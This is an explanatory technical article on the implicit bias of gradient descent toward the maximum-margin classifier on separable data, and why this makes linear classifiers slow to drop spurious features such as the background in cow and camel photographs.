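# Why gradient descent favours the invariant classifier on separable data, and why it takes so long to reach it

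## What are invariant and spurious features, and what is the puzzle?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels on a collection of examples. It can give weight to anything in the input that helps predict those labels, even something that has little to do with what the label names. The usual illustration is a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. The animal's shape determines the label, while the background is only correlated with it. A classifier that separates green pictures from beige ones will get most of the examples right, but it will mislabel a cow on a beach.

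Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, offered the cows and camels as a thought experiment. A real observation lies behind it. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-recognition service. For a cow in an alpine pasture the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence; for a cow on a beach its top labels were things like water, beach and seashore, with no animal among them. A few photographs don't prove much, but the same paper has a proper experiment, with pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. A network misclassified 19% of the animal pictures from camera sites in its training data and 41% of those from new sites. (Some later papers, among them Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*,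 credit Beery and colleagues with a network that told camels from cows. There was no such network.)

The problem persists in models newer than the networks of 2018. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on synthetic images built around 124 misleading cues, such as ski poles in the hands of someone who is only walking. The models correctly answered between 23% and 51% of the questions about these images, compared with 64% to 85% of ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Yang and colleagues picked the cues from cases that one strong model had already got wrong, so the gap is evidence that such cues exist and that they mislead many models, but not of how often they matter.

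### The terms

An *invariant feature* is a part of the input whose relation to the label is the same in training and in every test setting under consideration. Here that is the animal's shape. A *spurious feature* is a part of the input that correlates with the label in training, but the correlation may change or reverse at test time. Green is spurious here, even though it does predict cow in the training pictures. An *invariant classifier* is one whose output does not depend on the spurious feature.

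Most of the theory concerns *linear classifiers*. Write x_inv for the invariant feature (one number or several) and x_sp for the spurious one. A linear classifier multiplies each by a weight and adds up:

f(x) = w_inv · x_inv + w_sp · x_sp

The classifier outputs +1 ("cow") if the result is positive and −1 ("camel") if it is negative. In the linear case, the invariant classifier is the one with w_sp = 0.

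The *margin* of a point is its label times the classifier's output, m = y f(x), where y is +1 or −1. The classifier is correct on a point when the margin is positive. Dividing the margin by the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, gives the signed distance from the point to the decision boundary, the line or plane where f(x) = 0. Data are *separable* if some linear classifier gives every training point a positive margin.

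*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is the standard recipe for training. It pools all the training data, wherever they came from, and looks for weights that make the average loss small:

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(m_i)

where m_i is the margin of the i-th of n points and ℓ turns a margin into a penalty. Two penalties matter here, the *exponential loss* ℓ(m) = e^(−m) and the *logistic loss* ℓ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)). Logistic loss is the one that people use in practice, and exponential loss is easier to calculate with. For points with a comfortable margin they barely differ: at m = 5 both come to about 0.0067. Neither reaches zero at any finite margin.

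*Gradient descent* lowers the loss by repeated small steps downhill, each of the form

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

where ∇L(w) is the gradient, the direction of steepest increase, and η is the step size. *Gradient flow* is the limit of infinitely small steps, dw/dt = −∇L(w). Training time t is the number of steps times the step size, so a thousand steps of size 0.01 make t = 10.

On separable data, doubling any weights that classify every example correctly doubles all the margins and lowers the loss. No finite weights minimise the loss, so the weights keep growing under gradient descent, and the direction in which they grow determines the classifier's predictions.

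### Cows and camels as four points

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, reduced the example to two numbers per picture. The invariant feature equals the label, x_inv = y. The spurious feature is x_sp = yB with probability p, and −yB otherwise. The probability p, which is at least 0.5 and below 1, determines how strongly the background correlates with the label, and B is the size of the background signal relative to the shape signal. The points where background and label agree form the *majority group*, and the rest form the *minority group*.

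With p = 0.9, B = 1, and cows and camels equally common, the whole dataset looks like this:

| Picture | y | x_inv | x_sp | Group | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | +1 | +1 | +1 | majority | 0.45 | w_inv + w_sp |
| Camel on sand | −1 | −1 | −1 | majority | 0.45 | w_inv + w_sp |
| Cow on sand | +1 | +1 | −1 | minority | 0.05 | w_inv − w_sp |
| Camel on grass | −1 | −1 | +1 | minority | 0.05 | w_inv − w_sp |

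There are only two different margins, one for each group. Under exponential loss, and for any B, the average loss is therefore

L = p e^(−(w_inv + B w_sp)) + (1 − p) e^(−(w_inv − B w_sp))

The *spurious ratio*, r = B w_sp / w_inv with w_inv positive, measures how much such a classifier uses the background relative to the shape. It is zero for the invariant classifier. The classifier gets the minority group right exactly when w_inv − B w_sp is positive, which is the same as r being below 1. When r is above 1, the background outweighs the shape and the classifier labels every cow on sand a camel.

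A wide band of classifiers lies between these, all with the same training accuracy. Ahuja and colleagues point out, for a close variant of the problem, that the training error is zero whenever w_inv exceeds the absolute value of w_sp (for B = 1), but only w_sp = 0 is safe against every change in the background. With w_inv = 2 and w_sp = 1, for example, r = 0.5 and the classifier gets all four points right. It would still get them right if the correlation reversed and most cows stood on sand. But it can fail if the background signal becomes stronger than it ever was in training. A cow with x_sp = −3 gets the score 2 − 3 = −1 and is classified as a camel. In general, the classifier fails once an opposing background exceeds B/r in size. In richer problems, a background of ordinary strength can cause errors, because some animals have shapes that are hard to make out and so sit close to the boundary.

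### Why the older explanations do not fit

Two good explanations of why trained classifiers use spurious features already existed by 2020, but each assumes something that the four points lack.

One possible explanation for why a classifier uses the spurious feature is that the invariant feature is noisy. Ahuja and colleagues call invariant features *fully informative* if, once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label, and *partially informative* if it does. In the partial case, using the spurious feature improves accuracy on the training distribution. For example, suppose that both features equal the label plus independent Gaussian noise. The most accurate classifier then weights each feature by one over its noise variance, so the spurious feature gets zero weight only when the invariant one has no noise.

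*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of this setup in which one dependable feature matches the label, for example, 95% of the time, while many weak and easily manipulated features together do better than 99%, so a classifier has to use the weak features to gain the last few per cent of accuracy. In the simulations in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), the invariant coordinates had a noise variance of 100 and the spurious ones a variance of 1. Large models did badly on minority groups, but only if the spurious features were informative enough relative to the invariant ones and the majority group was large enough.

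The other explanation is that networks favour simple features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which two features each predict the label perfectly, but one needs only a straight boundary and the other a boundary in several pieces. In one dataset, each image had a handwritten digit (zero or one) above a photograph of a vehicle (a car or a truck), and either half was enough to determine the label. The networks used only the digit. Their performance fell to chance when Shah and colleagues scrambled the digits, but hardly changed when they scrambled the vehicles.

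In the four-point problem, the invariant feature has no noise. It is a single number that a straight line through the origin splits perfectly, so it is as simple as a feature can be. The spurious feature is wrong 10% of the time. Under either of the older accounts, a classifier should have no reason to use the spurious feature, but gradient descent uses it anyway. This is the puzzle of Nagarajan and colleagues. They trained a linear classifier on 2,048 points drawn from this problem with B = 1, and the share of the weight on the background seemed to settle at a level that rose with p, even after long training.

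The same thing happens in less simplified problems. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, kept the noiseless invariant feature, set p = 0.9 and B = 10, and added 298 coordinates of pure noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 such points reached 100% training accuracy and a loss of around one billionth. On test data where the background agreed with the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, and it had still not risen above chance after 50,000 passes over the training data. Photographs are weaker evidence. Hair colour in a portrait determines the label "blonde", yet Sagawa and colleagues found that large networks with zero training error still mislabelled more than 60% of blond men, the group with the highest error rate. But with photographs it is hard to rule out that the spurious cue was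 simpler to learn, an explanation that the linear experiments exclude.

### What makes a task easy

To be sure that no ordinary difficulty was causing the failure, Nagarajan and colleagues wrote down five conditions for a task that ought to be easy:

1. The invariant features predict the label perfectly in every setting, training or test.
2. The distribution of the invariant features is the same in every setting.
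3. Within each class, the spurious feature is independent of the invariant ones.
4. The spurious feature is a single number that takes just two values in training, +B and −B.
5. The input consists of the invariant and spurious features side by side, not mixed together.

The four-point problem meets all five conditions, each of which rules out a failure with a different cause. Without perfect prediction, the failure is the one described in the noise account. If the invariant feature itself may shift, the classifier can fail even when there is no background feature. For example, if the true boundary lies at −0.5 and the training animals lie at ±2 and ±3, the classifier puts its boundary at 0 and misclassifies a test cow at −0.4. If shape and background are linked within a class, so that x_inv + x_sp is always 1 for cows and −1 for camels, their sum can separate the classes by a wider gap than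 shape alone. Many weak spurious features can add up to one that is right on every training point. Finally, if the second input mixes the features as x_inv + x_sp, with x_sp equal to ±0.5, its sign always matches the label, so a classifier will give it weight and rely on the background as well as the shape.

These conditions are strict, and real photographs break most of them. This makes a failure under them more informative, because its cause probably affects harder tasks too, alongside other causes.

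### The answer in outline

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on separable data the direction of the weights converges to the *maximum-margin classifier*, the linear separator whose closest training point is as far away as possible. The loss does not explicitly favour this classifier. A preference that comes from the training algorithm rather than the loss is called an *implicit bias*.

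Sometimes the maximum-margin classifier itself uses the background, so more training doesn't fix the problem. Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to a *geometric skew*, a difference between the groups in how hard they are to separate by shape. The experiment of Puli and colleagues also ends at a classifier that uses the background, but the cause there is the noise coordinates, which let a classifier memorise the few minority points.

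The four points have no such skew, and their maximum-margin classifier is the invariant one. But they do have a *statistical skew*, with nine majority points for every minority point. This skew tilts the weights toward the background in the first steps of training, and the tilt then shrinks only in proportion to one over the logarithm of training time. The classifier that Nagarajan and colleagues trained was still converging to w_sp = 0, but too slowly for the change to be visible.

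## Why does gradient descent end at the maximum-margin classifier?

On separable data, gradient descent keeps turning the weights until they line up with the maximum-margin classifier, even though lengthening them in the first separating direction it reaches would also keep lowering the loss. This happens because the exponential in the loss gives the points closest to the boundary nearly all the influence over the weights.

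Here z_i = y_i x_i is a training point multiplied by its label, so the margin is m_i = w · z_i for both cows and camels. All logarithms are natural.

### The weights have to grow

Under exponential loss, the downhill direction is

−∇L(w) = (1/n) Σ e^(−m_i) z_i

Each point pulls the weights in the direction of its own z_i, with a strength of e^(−m_i). For any separator w*, w* · z_i is positive for every point. The component of the downhill direction along w* is therefore a sum of positive numbers, so it can't be zero at any finite weights, and gradient descent can't come to rest there.

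With a small enough step size, each step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the gradient's squared length. The loss cannot drop below zero, so these squared lengths have a finite sum, and the gradient must go to zero. On separable data, this can happen only if every e^(−m_i) goes to zero, which means that all the margins, and the weights with them, go to infinity. Soudry and colleagues prove this as a lemma for a broad class of decreasing losses, convex or not.

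The lemma leaves open whether the direction of the weights, w/‖w‖, settles down, and where.

### The closest points take over

Suppose the boundary does settle. Take two training points, one at distance 1 from the final boundary and the other at distance 1.5. When the weights have length 2, the points' margins are 2 and 3, and the closer point counts e ≈ 2.7 times as much in the gradient. At length 10 the margins are 10 and 15, and the ratio is about 148. At length 20 the ratio is about 22,000, so the farther point contributes almost nothing to the gradient compared with the closer one.

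The points at the smallest distance are the *support vectors*. Late in training they supply nearly all of the gradient. The weights are the starting point plus the sum of all the steps so far, and since that sum grows without limit, whatever happened early on becomes negligible next to the later steps. The limiting direction is therefore a combination of support vectors with no negative coefficients. Scale it so that the smallest margin is exactly 1, and call the result ŵ:

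ŵ = Σ α_i z_i, with α_i ≥ 0, and α_i = 0 unless ŵ · z_i = 1

This is the optimality condition of the maximum-margin problem, which is usually written as: find the shortest w such that w · z_i ≥ 1 for every point. (If the smallest margin is 1, the closest point lies at distance 1/‖w‖, so the shortest w keeps it farthest away.) To see why the condition is enough, let v be any other vector whose margins are all at least 1. Then

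v · ŵ = Σ α_i (v · z_i) ≥ Σ α_i = Σ α_i (ŵ · z_i) = ‖ŵ‖²

But v · ŵ is at most ‖v‖ ‖ŵ‖, so v is at least as long as ŵ.

Gradient descent also corrects a tilt away from the maximum-margin direction. In the dataset that Soudry and colleagues use as an illustration, the support vectors are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), plus their mirror images with the opposite label. By symmetry the maximum-margin direction is the diagonal, with ŵ = (0.5, 0.5). If the first weight exceeds the second by 2, the margin of (0.5, 1.5) is 2 lower than that of (1.5, 0.5), so its term in the gradient is e² ≈ 7.4 times as large. That term mostly increases the second weight, which reduces the tilt.

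### The theorem

The argument so far assumed that the direction settles. Soudry and colleagues prove it, along with the speed of growth:

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

The residual ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every separable dataset and grows at most like log log t for the rest. In both cases ŵ log t grows faster than ρ(t), so w/‖w‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖.

The theorem holds under mild conditions. The data must be separable, and the loss must be positive, decrease to zero, and be smooth, meaning that its slope changes at a rate of at most some constant β. The slope must also have an *exponential tail*, meaning that for large margins m it approaches −e^(−m), with a relative error that shrinks exponentially. Logistic loss meets these conditions. For smooth losses, the step size must be below 2/(βσ²), where σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix, a measure of how large the inputs are. Exponential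 loss is not smooth everywhere, but the theorem still holds for it if the step size is below one over the initial loss. Gradient descent can start from any point. The bound on the step size may be stricter than necessary, since *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves a similar result with any constant step size for a version of logistic regression in which an adversary perturbs the inputs.

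The classifiers here have no intercept, so their boundaries pass through the origin. Appending a constant 1 to every input adds an intercept b, but the limit then minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the textbook maximum-margin classifier minimises only ‖w‖².

For gradient flow with exponential loss, the proof is short. Soudry and colleagues sum the losses instead of averaging them, which only changes the unit of time. When w = ŵ log t, each support vector has weight e^(−log t) = 1/t in the negative gradient, because ŵ · z_i = 1. All other points have ŵ · z_i ≥ θ for some θ > 1, so their weights are at most 1/t^θ and soon become negligible. The velocity of ŵ log t is ŵ/t, which shrinks at the same rate as the support vectors' weights. Adding a fixed vector w̃ to w, with e^(−w̃ · z_i) = α_i for every support vector, makes the negative gradient match this velocity, because the support vectors' contributions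 then sum to Σ α_i z_i / t = ŵ/t.

Let r(t) be whatever remains, r = w − ŵ log t − w̃, and write u_i = r · z_i. The support vectors' contribution to the growth of ‖r‖² is

(2/t) Σ α_i (e^(−u_i) − 1) u_i

No term of this sum is positive, because e^(−u) − 1 and u have opposite signs. The other points contribute at most a constant times 1/t^θ, which has a finite integral over all later time because θ > 1. So r stays bounded, and so does ρ = w̃ + r.

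The exceptional datasets contain a support vector with α_i = 0, a point that lies on the margin but does not help determine it. For this point, the proof would require e^(−w̃ · z_i) to equal zero, which is impossible for any finite w̃, so the residual keeps growing. Such datasets have probability zero when the data are sampled from a continuous distribution.

### Why the direction lags so far behind the loss

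The smallest possible example has a single training point, x = (1, 0) with label +1. Soudry and colleagues solve it exactly. The first weight obeys dw₁/dt = e^(−w₁), and the second never changes because the point's second coordinate is 0. Starting from w = (0, 1), the solution is w₁ = log(t + 1) and w₂ = 1, with a loss of 1/(t + 1). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0).

| Training time t | Loss | Angle from the maximum-margin direction |
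|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻³ | 8.2° |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 4.1° |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 2.1° |
| 10²⁴ | 10⁻²⁴ | 1.0° |

Nothing pushes the second weight back to zero. It shrinks relative to the first weight only because the first weight keeps growing. That growth is logarithmic, so halving the angle requires squaring the training time.

The general case works the same way. If ρ⊥ is the part of the residual perpendicular to ŵ, the tangent of the angle between w and ŵ is roughly ‖ρ⊥‖ / (‖ŵ‖ log t), where ‖ρ⊥‖ is bounded. The loss falls like e^(−log t) = 1/t, because it decays exponentially with the margins, and the support vectors have margins of log t plus a bounded term.

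Soudry and colleagues give the full set of rates:

| Quantity | Almost every dataset | Exceptional datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between w/‖w‖ and ŵ/‖ŵ‖ | 1/log t | log log t / log t |
| One minus the cosine of the angle | 1/log² t | (log log t / log t)² |
| Shortfall of the smallest distance from its maximum | 1/log t | 1/log t |
| Training loss | 1/t | 1/t |

The second row looks faster than the first but describes the same angle, since 1 − cos φ is about φ²/2 for small φ.

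Soudry and colleagues describe these upper bounds as tight, except perhaps for the log log factors. This means that some dataset converges this slowly, so no better bound could hold for all datasets. They offer the one-point example as proof. It proves tightness for the direction, the angle and the loss, but not for the margin, because the point's distance from the boundary falls short of its maximum by only about 1/(2 log² t). The shortfall is of order 1/log t only if the support vectors end up with unequal margins. This happens when their α_i differ, because ρ · z_i = −log α_i in the limit. It also happens in the four-point problem, where the two groups differ in size.

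Gradient descent converges faster on some datasets, even though the bound is tight. The two support vectors at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) have equal coefficients, so their residual eventually points along ŵ, and any initial tilt decays like a power of t. Convergence is logarithmically slow only when a component perpendicular to ŵ persists. This component can come from an imbalance between the support vectors or, as in the one-point example, from a starting weight that none of them can correct.

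A more recent paper makes the 1/t rate for the loss precise. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, scales the data so that no point is longer than 1. Let γ = 1/‖ŵ‖ be the distance of the closest point from the maximum-margin boundary. Then, under exponential loss, the length of the gradient always lies between γL and L. Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so dL/dt lies between −L² and −γ²L², and integrating gives

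1 / (1/L(0) + t) ≤ L(t) ≤ 1 / (1/L(0) + γ²t)

Bao is mainly interested in the early phase, when the direction improves much faster than the asymptotic rate would suggest. This fast phase provably reaches a cosine of about γ, or √γ on favourable data, though the early alignment in Bao's simulations is better than that. In the four-point problem, with B = 1 and the points rescaled to length 1, γ is 0.71. A cosine of 0.71 is an angle of 45 degrees, or a spurious ratio of r = 1, which is just where the classifier starts to get the minority group right. The guarantee is therefore of little help here, since it leaves all further improvement to the slow phase.

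### Validation loss can rise while the classifier improves

Soudry and colleagues point out that the loss on a *validation set*, labelled examples kept out of training, can mislead the many people who use it to decide when to stop. Suppose the maximum-margin classifier gets one validation point wrong, with ŵ · z = −c. As the weights grow, that point's margin becomes about −c log t, so its logistic loss is about c log t. The validation loss therefore eventually rises without limit, even if the number of errors is falling.

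This pattern appeared in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An epoch is one pass over the training data.

| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Stopping training at the lowest validation loss in this table would have kept the network with the most errors. The paper's practical advice is to watch the validation error instead. The theorem doesn't cover a network of this kind, so the experiment illustrates the effect but doesn't confirm the explanation.

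In the four-point problem, a validation set from the same distribution would not show that the classifier still relies on the background. The limiting classifier gets every example in such a set right. As soon as r drops below 1, the validation error is zero, and the validation loss falls together with the training loss.

### The tail of the loss

Everything above assumes that the loss decays exponentially as the margin m grows. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) relaxed this assumption in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They found that, under some technical conditions, gradient descent still reaches the maximum-margin direction if the slope of the loss decays faster than every power of 1/m, but generally not if it decays only polynomially.

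The two points at distances 1 and 1.5 show why. If the slope of the loss is −1/m², the closer point pulls 1.5² = 2.25 times as hard as the farther one, whether the weights have length 10 or 1,000. The farther point therefore still affects the final direction. The direction does converge, but not, in general, to that of the maximum-margin classifier. *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* identifies the limit for a broad class of losses, including polynomial ones, as the solution of a related optimisation problem. The hinge loss is exactly zero beyond a certain margin, so gradient descent on it typically stops at finite weights that depend on where it started.

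Nacson and colleagues compare tails that lead to the maximum margin and show that, with a fixed step size, the exponential tail has the best rate for the margin, 1/log t, among those they consider. They call this result somewhat surprising and say they have no intuitive explanation for it. Step sizes that grow as the gradient shrinks can beat this rate.

A rough calculation partly explains why a tail heavier or lighter than the exponential can slow convergence. Suppose that one support vector has to pull K times as hard as another to keep the direction steady. Under exponential loss, their margins must then differ by log K, while the margins themselves grow like log t, so the relative tilt is log K / log t. With a heavier tail, such as a slope of −e^(−√m) at margin m, the margins grow faster, like log² t. But the curve is also flatter at those margins, so a factor of K in pull requires a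 difference of about 2 log t · log K. The relative tilt is then 2 log K / log t, twice as large as under exponential loss. With a lighter tail, such as a slope of −e^(−m²), the gradient shrinks so quickly that the weights grow only like √(log t), and on some datasets the margin converges no faster than 1/√(log t).

### A shorter proof, and data that no line separates

Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, reached the maximum-margin result by a different method at about the same time. The loss is so flat near zero that the standard tools for analysing gradient descent are of little use there, so they analyse the logarithm of the loss, whose slope stays steady.

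In the simplest setting, gradient flow from w = 0 with exponential loss, the core of the idea fits in a few lines. The gradient of log L has length ‖∇L‖/L, which is at least γ. So for every unit of distance that the weights travel, log L falls by at least γ. They have travelled at least ‖w‖, and log L started at zero, which gives −log L ≥ γ‖w‖. The point with the smallest margin contributes at most the whole summed loss nL, so that margin is at least −log(nL). Putting the two together,

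smallest margin / ‖w‖ ≥ γ − (log n)/‖w‖

No classifier can have a margin above γ, and ‖w‖ grows like log t, so the margin of gradient descent's classifier falls short of γ by an amount at most of order log n / log t.

Ji and Telgarsky's bound on the direction itself is weaker than that of Soudry and colleagues. The rate in Ji and Telgarsky's abstract, log log t / log t, bounds the squared distance between the directions, so it only shows that the distance shrinks like the square root of that rate. *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, their later paper, closes the gap for exponential loss with a rate of log n / log t, and shows that this rate is tight in both the number of examples n and time t.

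Where Ji and Telgarsky go further is on data that are not separable. If every direction gets some point wrong, scaling up the weights eventually raises the loss. There is then a single best set of finite weights, and gradient descent converges to it. The four-point problem turns into this case if someone mislabels exactly 10% of the pictures in each of its four rows. The minimum of the logistic loss is then at w_inv = log 9 ≈ 2.2 and w_sp = 0, because the background adds nothing to what the shape reveals about the label. With a small constant step size, gradient descent approaches this point exponentially fast. Odd as it sounds, random labelling errors would remove the delay. (Real labelling errors are seldom so evenly spread.)

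In the intermediate case, only part of the data is separable. Ji and Telgarsky divide any dataset into two parts. A point belongs to the separable part if some direction gives it a positive margin without giving any other point a negative one. The loss on the remaining points has a finite optimum v̄. Gradient descent follows the ray v̄ + s ū, with s growing like log t. Here ū is the maximum-margin direction for the separable part among all directions orthogonal to the remaining points.

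Suppose, for example, that the four-point problem also includes pictures without a visible animal, for which x_inv = 0. Let B = 1, and suppose 90% of the empty pastures are labelled "cow" and 90% of the empty deserts "camel". Because their labels conflict, these pictures form the part with a finite optimum, which under logistic loss is at w_sp = log 9 ≈ 2.2. The ordinary pictures form the separable part, for which ū points along the shape axis. The direction of the weights still converges to the invariant classifier, but only because w_inv grows without bound while w_sp settles at 2.2.

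## When is the maximum-margin classifier the invariant one?

Long training removes the spurious feature only if the maximum-margin classifier is invariant. In the four-point problem it is invariant for every correlation p below 1 and every background strength B, but a small change to the positions of the points can make it non-invariant.

### The proof for four points

The maximum-margin weights are the shortest that give every point a margin of at least 1. For the four points, this means two constraints:

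w_inv + B w_sp ≥ 1 (majority)

w_inv − B w_sp ≥ 1 (minority)

Whatever the sign of w_sp, the background lowers one of the two margins by B|w_sp|. The constraints therefore amount to w_inv ≥ 1 + B|w_sp|, and

‖w‖² = w_inv² + w_sp² ≥ (1 + B|w_sp|)² + w_sp² ≥ 1

Both inequalities become equalities only when w_inv = 1 and w_sp = 0. The maximum-margin weights are (1, 0), and the spurious ratio r is zero.

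This proof doesn't use the probability p. The size of a group affects how strongly it influences the weights during training (the statistical skew), but it doesn't change the constraints, so one minority point constrains the weights as much as a million do. At p = 1 there are no minority points, so the second constraint disappears and the solution becomes (1, B)/(1 + B²), which is (0.5, 0.5) for B = 1. In that case, adding a single cow on sand to any number of cows on grass and camels on sand reduces the weight on the background from 0.5 to zero. A random sample will almost always contain a cow on sand or a camel on grass. With p = 0.9, the chance that 100 pictures include neither is about 1 in 38,000.

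In a footnote to their version of the example, Ahuja and colleagues warn that a maximum-margin classifier solves this problem but not the general one.

### Moving the minority

Keep B = 1 and leave the majority at x_inv = ±1, but move the minority to x_inv = ±3. Perhaps the few cows that someone photographed on sand all happened to have very clear outlines. The constraints are now

w_inv + w_sp ≥ 1 (majority)

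3 w_inv − w_sp ≥ 1 (minority)

Ignore the minority for a moment. The shortest vector that satisfies the first constraint is (0.5, 0.5), because

w_inv² + w_sp² = ½(w_inv + w_sp)² + ½(w_inv − w_sp)² ≥ ½

This vector gives the minority a margin of 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so it also satisfies the second constraint and must be the maximum-margin solution. The closest point is 1/√0.5 ≈ 1.41 from its decision boundary, compared with 1 for the invariant classifier.

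Every training point is still on the correct side. But a test cow with x_inv = 1 that stands on sand gets a score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, exactly on the boundary, and a slightly stronger background turns it into a camel. (This happens to be one of the exceptional datasets of Soudry and colleagues, because the minority points lie on the margin with a coefficient of zero.)

The same calculation works for a minority at x_inv = ±k. For k up to 3, both constraints hold with equality, which gives w_inv = 2/(k + 1) and w_sp = (k − 1)/(k + 1). For larger k, the weights stay at (0.5, 0.5).

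| Minority position k | w_inv | w_sp | Closest point, maximum-margin classifier | Closest point, invariant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.34 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 1 |

Only k = 1 gives the invariant classifier. When the minority is the harder group, as at k = 0.5, the weight on the background is negative, so grass counts as evidence against a cow although most of the cows stand on it. The uniform-margin losses of Puli and colleagues, which favour equal margins instead of large ones, would not help here, since at k = 3 the weights (0.5, 0.5) already give every point a margin of 1.

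### Geometric skew

If cows on sand always had clearer outlines, shape and background would be linked within a class, which would break the third condition for an easy task. But a finite sample can show such a link even when the conditions hold, because the majority has nine times as many points and so probably includes the animal whose shape is hardest to make out.

Nagarajan and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let S be the training set and S_min its minority group. For any set of points T, let v(T) be the shortest weight vector on the invariant features alone that gives every point in T a margin of at least 1. A longer v(T) means T is harder to separate by shape, because the closest point in T is at distance 1/‖v(T)‖ from the decision boundary. In the example with the minority at ±3, ‖v(S_min)‖ is 1/3 and ‖v(S)‖ is 1. The geometric skew is the difference between these two lengths.

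A classifier that uses only shape must have length ‖v(S)‖. A shorter classifier is possible if the minority is easy to separate by shape. Setting w_sp = 1/B gives every majority point a margin of 1 without using shape, and subtracts 1 from the margin of every minority point. Adding twice the minority's separator, v(S_min), brings the minority margins back to 2 − 1 = 1. The separator must not push any majority point to the wrong side, so the derivation replaces v(S_min) with a possibly longer vector, ṽ(S_min), which also gives every majority point a margin of at least zero. (On the image data that Nagarajan and colleagues tried, the two lengths were nearly the same.) The squared length of the resulting classifier is 4‖ṽ(S_min)‖² + 1/B², and the maximum-margin classifier can't be longer.

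It can't be much shorter either, unless it uses the background. The background adds at most B|w_sp| to any margin, so shape has to supply at least 1 − B|w_sp| on every point, and this takes a length of at least (1 − B|w_sp|)‖v(S)‖. Putting the two together,

(1 − B|w_sp|) ‖v(S)‖ ≤ √(4‖ṽ(S_min)‖² + 1/B²)

With κ = ‖ṽ(S_min)‖/‖v(S)‖ and c = 1/(2B‖v(S)‖), this rearranges to

B|w_sp| ≥ 1 − 2√(κ² + c²)

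The printed theorem has κ where the derivation gives κ². The squared version is stronger because κ is at most 1. A similar argument applied to the majority alone shows that w_sp is positive when the skew is large enough.

The upper bound comes from the group that the background works against. On that group, shape has to supply a margin of 1 + B|w_sp|. If the minority is the easier group to separate, this takes a length of at least (1 + B|w_sp|)‖v(S_min)‖. The whole classifier is no longer than ‖v(S)‖, because v(S) on its own is a valid separator. Hence

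B|w_sp| ≤ ‖v(S)‖/‖v(S_min)‖ − 1

In the example with the minority at ±3 and B = 1, the true value of B w_sp is 0.5. The upper bound is 2. The lower bound is −0.2, which is uninformative, because c is as large as 0.5. At B = 10 the true value is still 0.5, but c falls to 0.05 and the lower bound rises to 0.33. Nagarajan and colleagues say they did not try to make the bounds tight.

The bounds do explain why a stronger training correlation does more damage. Reversing the background changes a point's margin by 2B|w_sp|, so points on the margin are misclassified once B|w_sp| exceeds 0.5. As p approaches 1, the minority shrinks and becomes easy to separate, κ goes to zero, and the lower bound approaches 1 if c is small. As p approaches 0.5, the groups become about equally hard to separate and the upper bound goes to zero.

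### Do more data really need larger norms?

Adding points to a dataset can only add constraints, so ‖v(T)‖ never falls as T grows. The theorem requires the stronger condition that ‖v(T)‖ keeps growing noticeably between a set the size of the minority and the full training set.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on MNIST's handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They multiplied each image's 784 pixels by a random matrix and set negative results to zero, which produced 50,000 random features per image. A linear classifier on these features can separate the training data. The length of the maximum-margin separator did grow with the number of images, both here and on two classes of CIFAR-10. They then added one spurious feature with values ±100, about a tenth of the length of the vector of other features. At test time, the spurious feature always disagreed with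 the label. The maximum-margin classifier's test accuracy fell progressively as the spurious feature's correlation with the label in training rose from none (p = 0.5) to perfect (p = 1).

This agrees with the theorem, but the setting is special because the datasets had at most 6,400 images, far fewer than the 50,000 features. With so many more features than images, a linear classifier can usually separate even random labels. Part of the growth in length may therefore come from memorising odd images rather than from telling similar digits apart.

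Their other example doesn't have this problem. It uses an obesity dataset with only 20 features per person, such as height, weight and habits. A maximum-margin classifier trained on the original data hardly used the public transport feature (0.008 of the length of the weight vector) and made no errors on the test set. Nagarajan and colleagues then drew a biased training set in which public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The feature's share rose to 0.12. Accuracy was 99.5% on test cases where public transport agreed with the label and 57.2% where it disagreed. The length of the separator based on the other features again grew with the number of people.

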